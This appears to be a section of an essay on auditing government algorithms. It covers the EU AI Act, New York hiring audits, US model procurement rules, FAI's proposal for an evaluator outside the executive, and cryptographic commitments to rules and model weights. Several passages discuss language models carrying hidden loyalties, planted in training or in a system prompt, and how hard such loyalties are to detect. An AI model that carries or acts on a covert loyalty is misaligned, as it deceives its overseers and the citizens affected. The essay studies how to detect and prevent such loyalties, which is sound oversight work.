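The EU's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that governments use for welfare, hiring, policing and migration. The company or agency that provides such a system must enter it in an EU database, and a public body that uses it must register that use. Before first using the system, the public body must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, including how it will use the system, who might be harmed, how staff will supervise it and what will happen if things go wrong. It must send the results to a supervisory authority and enter a summary in the database.

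These duties are not yet in force. In November 2025 the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) told parliament that the rules for high-risk systems would apply to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to all systems from 2030. Five days later the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the starting date for most high-risk government uses to 2 December 2027. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

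There are therefore no compliance figures, but the Netherlands' existing voluntary human rights assessment for algorithms gives some idea of what to expect. An evaluation found that the depth of these assessments varies widely, according to the Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). The Dutch regulator has also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms (MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026)), and a mislabelled system could escape the Act altogether.

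If a provider thinks its system is not high-risk even though it falls in one of the Act's listed fields, the provider must still register it and briefly explain why. This makes a self-serving classification easier to challenge, provided someone reads the entry.

Under the Act, the public would learn who supplies a system, which public body uses it, what it is for and, in outline, how it works. Nobody has to state who chose the system's target or whom the rule exempts. The public body writes its own assessment. The questions concern harm to the people affected, but a hidden favour mostly benefits people who do not appear on the form. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed part of the database that only the Commission and national authorities can open.

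### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires more than registration. Since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on software to choose among job candidates has had to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the software.

Few employers seem to have done so. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had investigators search the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that largely replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such software or is ignoring the rule.

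Enforcement was weak too. The city department in charge reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the office's auditors had found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The test compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and it selects 100 men and 90 women. The rates are 20% and 18%, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.9, a ratio most employers would be willing to publish. Suppose also that 20 of the 190 successful candidates, ten men and ten women, are friends of a director and were selected through a hidden code. The published ratio is still 0.9. The audit shows that the software exists and how it treats a few large groups, but not who set its objective.

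New York bars auditors who helped build or use the software, or who have a financial stake in the employer or the supplier. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for asking awkward questions may lose work. The auditors whom Brazil sent to towns chosen by lottery did not face that risk.

### What American agencies learn from suppliers

American federal agencies publish the inventories of AI uses described in the first section. An entry may list the problem a system is meant to solve, but not who decided what counts as success.

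In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a supplier can show that its model qualifies by disclosing the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. The budget office's guidance of December 2025 requires suppliers to provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, help for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, including information about prompts and training, but a supplier can meet the minimum without disclosing its system prompt.

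Of these rules, one requiring suppliers to disclose the prompt would come closest to exposing an objective, because the aims in a prompt are written in ordinary words. An official who read Grok's prompt from February 2025 would have noticed the line protecting Musk and Trump. But a loyalty that came from training would not appear in the prompt. The supplier also discloses the prompt only to the agency, which can add its own instructions and need not publish them. The rule therefore does little to expose a favour sought by someone who works in that agency.

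### Reasons for secrecy

Governments' most common argument against full disclosure is that it would help cheats. The French family benefits agency refused to release the code of its welfare-scoring system because that would "give fraudsters the keys", as Mark and Morison recount. The American tax authority will not disclose how it trained the model that selects returns for audit. The Dutch interior ministry allows agencies to leave risk indicators out of the register for the same reason, if they can justify the omission.

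Preventing people from gaming the rules is a good reason to keep some things secret. If the tax office announced that it inspects any restaurant reporting a profit margin below 3%, many restaurants would report 4%. But that reason applies only to facts that people could use to change their behaviour or paperwork. Publishing the name of the official who approved the threshold, or the number of companies on an exemption list, would not help anyone cheat on their taxes.

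Officials and companies also cite cybersecurity, personal privacy and, as with Houston's teachers, trade secrets. These reasons can justify keeping information from the public, but they are much weaker grounds for keeping it from an auditor who is bound by confidentiality. Courts do not always accept even the argument about fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because it was too opaque. The government had kept the system's indicators secret.

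Much non-disclosure is probably not strategic. The Dutch government says that listing and assessing systems takes time and staff, and an OECD study that Mark and Morison cite attributes non-disclosure to a lack of capacity as well as political reluctance. A hidden group could still use the resulting gaps as cover.

### Who would look for loyalty to the executive?

Giving auditors confidential access only helps if they want to find the problem. FAI argues that in the United States nobody with adequate access has a reason to look for AI that is secretly loyal to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own testers all belong to that branch. They have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, since either would harm the government they work for, but no such reason to check whether it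 favours the president or their own department head. The Soviet party's control commissions had the same defect.

The executive also has power over the companies. It buys their models, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each. It also licenses chip exports, brings antitrust cases and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to use. FAI notes that officials under President Biden pressed social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic while publicly discussing legal changes that would have hurt those companies. Two lower courts found this probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

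A company that depends on the government can guess what evaluators would like and train its next model accordingly, so an official may not need to ask for a favour. FAI adds that the access an evaluator needs to check a model also gives the government a way to influence it.

FAI therefore proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive, either within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or as a new body. It would have legal authority to test the models that agencies use and the commercial products behind them, and it would report to Congress and publish what it could. Until then, FAI wants independent researchers to start testing the commercial models, partly because people would notice if the researchers were later shut out.

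The diagnosis is convincing, although it rests on an argument about incentives, and FAI offers no case of a model loyal to an American official. The remedy reduces the problem but shifts some of it to Congress. An evaluator that answers to Congress has little reason to look for loyalty to congressional leaders, whose staff use the same products. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, its leaders may not want an embarrassing report about either. The president also nominates the head of the GAO, though from candidates recommended by a congressional commission and for a single 15-year term.

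FAI also thinks that companies might welcome the evaluator, because they could then truthfully tell an official that nobody can plant a loyalty without being detected. The detection rates in the previous section are too low for companies to make that claim yet.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, draws on political theory to make a similar proposal, that state AI should be accountable to an authority separate from the executive. He takes the idea from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who thought that a government needed a separate branch for "control". Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, but there too the president nominates the members and the legislature confirms them. It may be safer to have several watchdogs answerable to different bodies, because a hidden group would then have to deceive or capture each of them. The Dutch data protection authority,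 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), has recommended something like this, with audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists all investigating independently.

### Access by invitation

Outside evaluators of the leading AI companies mostly have no legal right of access, so the companies decide what evaluators see and may publish. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had given METR internal data, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

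The explanation is plausible, and METR still published its conclusion that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

This assessment did not concern secret loyalties, and the redactions do not suggest that Anthropic was hiding one. But the same arrangement would seriously weaken an audit of hidden control, because the executive who approves the redactions might be the person with the most to lose. An evaluator with a legal right of access could at least show the full evidence to a second body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, which could judge whether the company's reasons accounted for every redaction.

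### Experts and the public

Many reformers want governments to explain automated decisions better, but Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the usual explanations can leave citizens more dependent on other people.

One kind of explanation tells a person what would have changed the result. The housing office might tell an applicant with 68 points that she would have received a flat if she had scored 70. She then knows what to aim for, but not whether the rule makes sense, and Pamuk objects that this gives the state more power over how she lives. In the imaginary office, the letter would be true but badly misleading, because the cut-off would have been lower if the 400 flats had not gone to people with the code, and she might have qualified with 68.

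The other kind involves examining the model itself. When a model is too complex to read, experts often build a simpler one that imitates it and shows which factors mattered most. They choose what the simpler model includes, and could use that choice to hide something. Officials often do not understand the systems, so these experts tend to come from outside firms, sometimes the ones that built the system. Citizens cannot check the experts' work any more than they could check the government's.

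Pamuk's best evidence comes from a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which estimates the risk that a child will suffer harm at home. The county was unusually open. It published data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch its staff at work. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the predictions. The county's openness led to a dispute among academics, but county officials never publicly defended the choices behind the tool to the families it affected.

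She would require officials to justify the system as a whole by explaining why it pursues its particular target, how well it does so, and who gains and loses, in a forum where citizens or their representatives can answer back. She applies this to the State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose posts supported terrorist groups. It would be more useful to know how officials defined support for terrorism, which groups' posts they trained the system on, and how many wrongly revoked visas they were willing to accept than to see a list of the phrases that most influenced the system's results, which would raise more questions than it answered.

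This approach suits disputes about aims. The council would have to explain in public why ten years in "essential administration" should count for more than a serious illness, and people could judge the answer without training in computing. In the English exam case, people rejected the formula as unfair even though, according to Pamuk, it was legal.

Public justification works less well for secret exceptions. Ofqual published results by type of school, so the public could see that private schools had gained, but no office publishes separate results for the deputy mayor's friends. Officials can also lie about their purposes, and Pamuk admits that her method depends on a critical audience and real ways to punish officials. A public justification does at least record who gave which reasons, and leaked minutes could later contradict those reasons. But finding the 400 unexplained tenants still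 takes an expert with complete records, so citizens have to rely on experts to some extent.

### Fingerprinting a rule

Cryptography can reduce how much citizens have to take on trust. An office, such as the housing office, could use a cryptographic commitment to fix its rule in advance without revealing it, so that others can later check that it has not switched to another.

1. Before applications open, the office writes its complete rule into a computer file. It adds a long random number, so that nobody can discover the rule by guessing likely versions and testing each one.
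2. A standard program turns the file into a fingerprint, which with one common method is a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing the points for illness from 20 to 21 gives a completely different one.
3. The office prints the fingerprint in a newspaper and keeps the file to itself.
4. It decides all 20,000 applications.
5. It gives an auditor the file and the complete records. She computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the newspaper. Then she applies the rule to every applicant and compares her results with the list of tenants.

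The method works only if the office cannot find a second rule with the same fingerprint. A fingerprint made by adding up the numbers in the rule would fail, because 20 points for illness and a cut-off of 70 give the same total, 90, as 25 points and a cut-off of 65. With a sound modern fingerprinting technique, nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

The first three steps prove only that the rule existed on the day the newspaper appeared. The office might still ignore it, so the recalculation is needed to prove that the office applied the same rule to everyone. If the file contains only the published points formula, the recalculated results will not match for the 400 flats that went to people with the code, even if a separate program made the switch after the ranking.

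*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes how an office could prove this without showing anyone the rule or the applicants' data. The office would use zero-knowledge proofs, which are calculations that convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It would also have to commit to each applicant's data and to the full list of applicants and flats. If it didn't commit to the full list, it could prove its case for the 600 ordinary tenants and leave out the other 400.

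None of this shows that the rule is fair. Suppose the secret file first sets aside 400 flats for people with the code, then ranks everyone else by points. The office applies this rule to all 20,000 people, and every proof succeeds. Someone has to read the file to find the problem. If the rule instead gives many points for "essential administration", the office can publish the whole file and still pass. It would also pass if officials had falsely recorded their friends as seriously ill, because a fingerprint protects the data from later changes but cannot show whether the data were true when recorded.

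An office can fingerprint a language model's weights and system prompt in the same way. An inspector could then check that the prompt the office gives her is the one it committed to last March. To repeat a decision, she would also need the exact input and settings, since the same model can answer the same question differently each time. She could read the prompt, but a matching fingerprint for the weights would confirm only that she had the right file, and she would still have to search it for a hidden loyalty.
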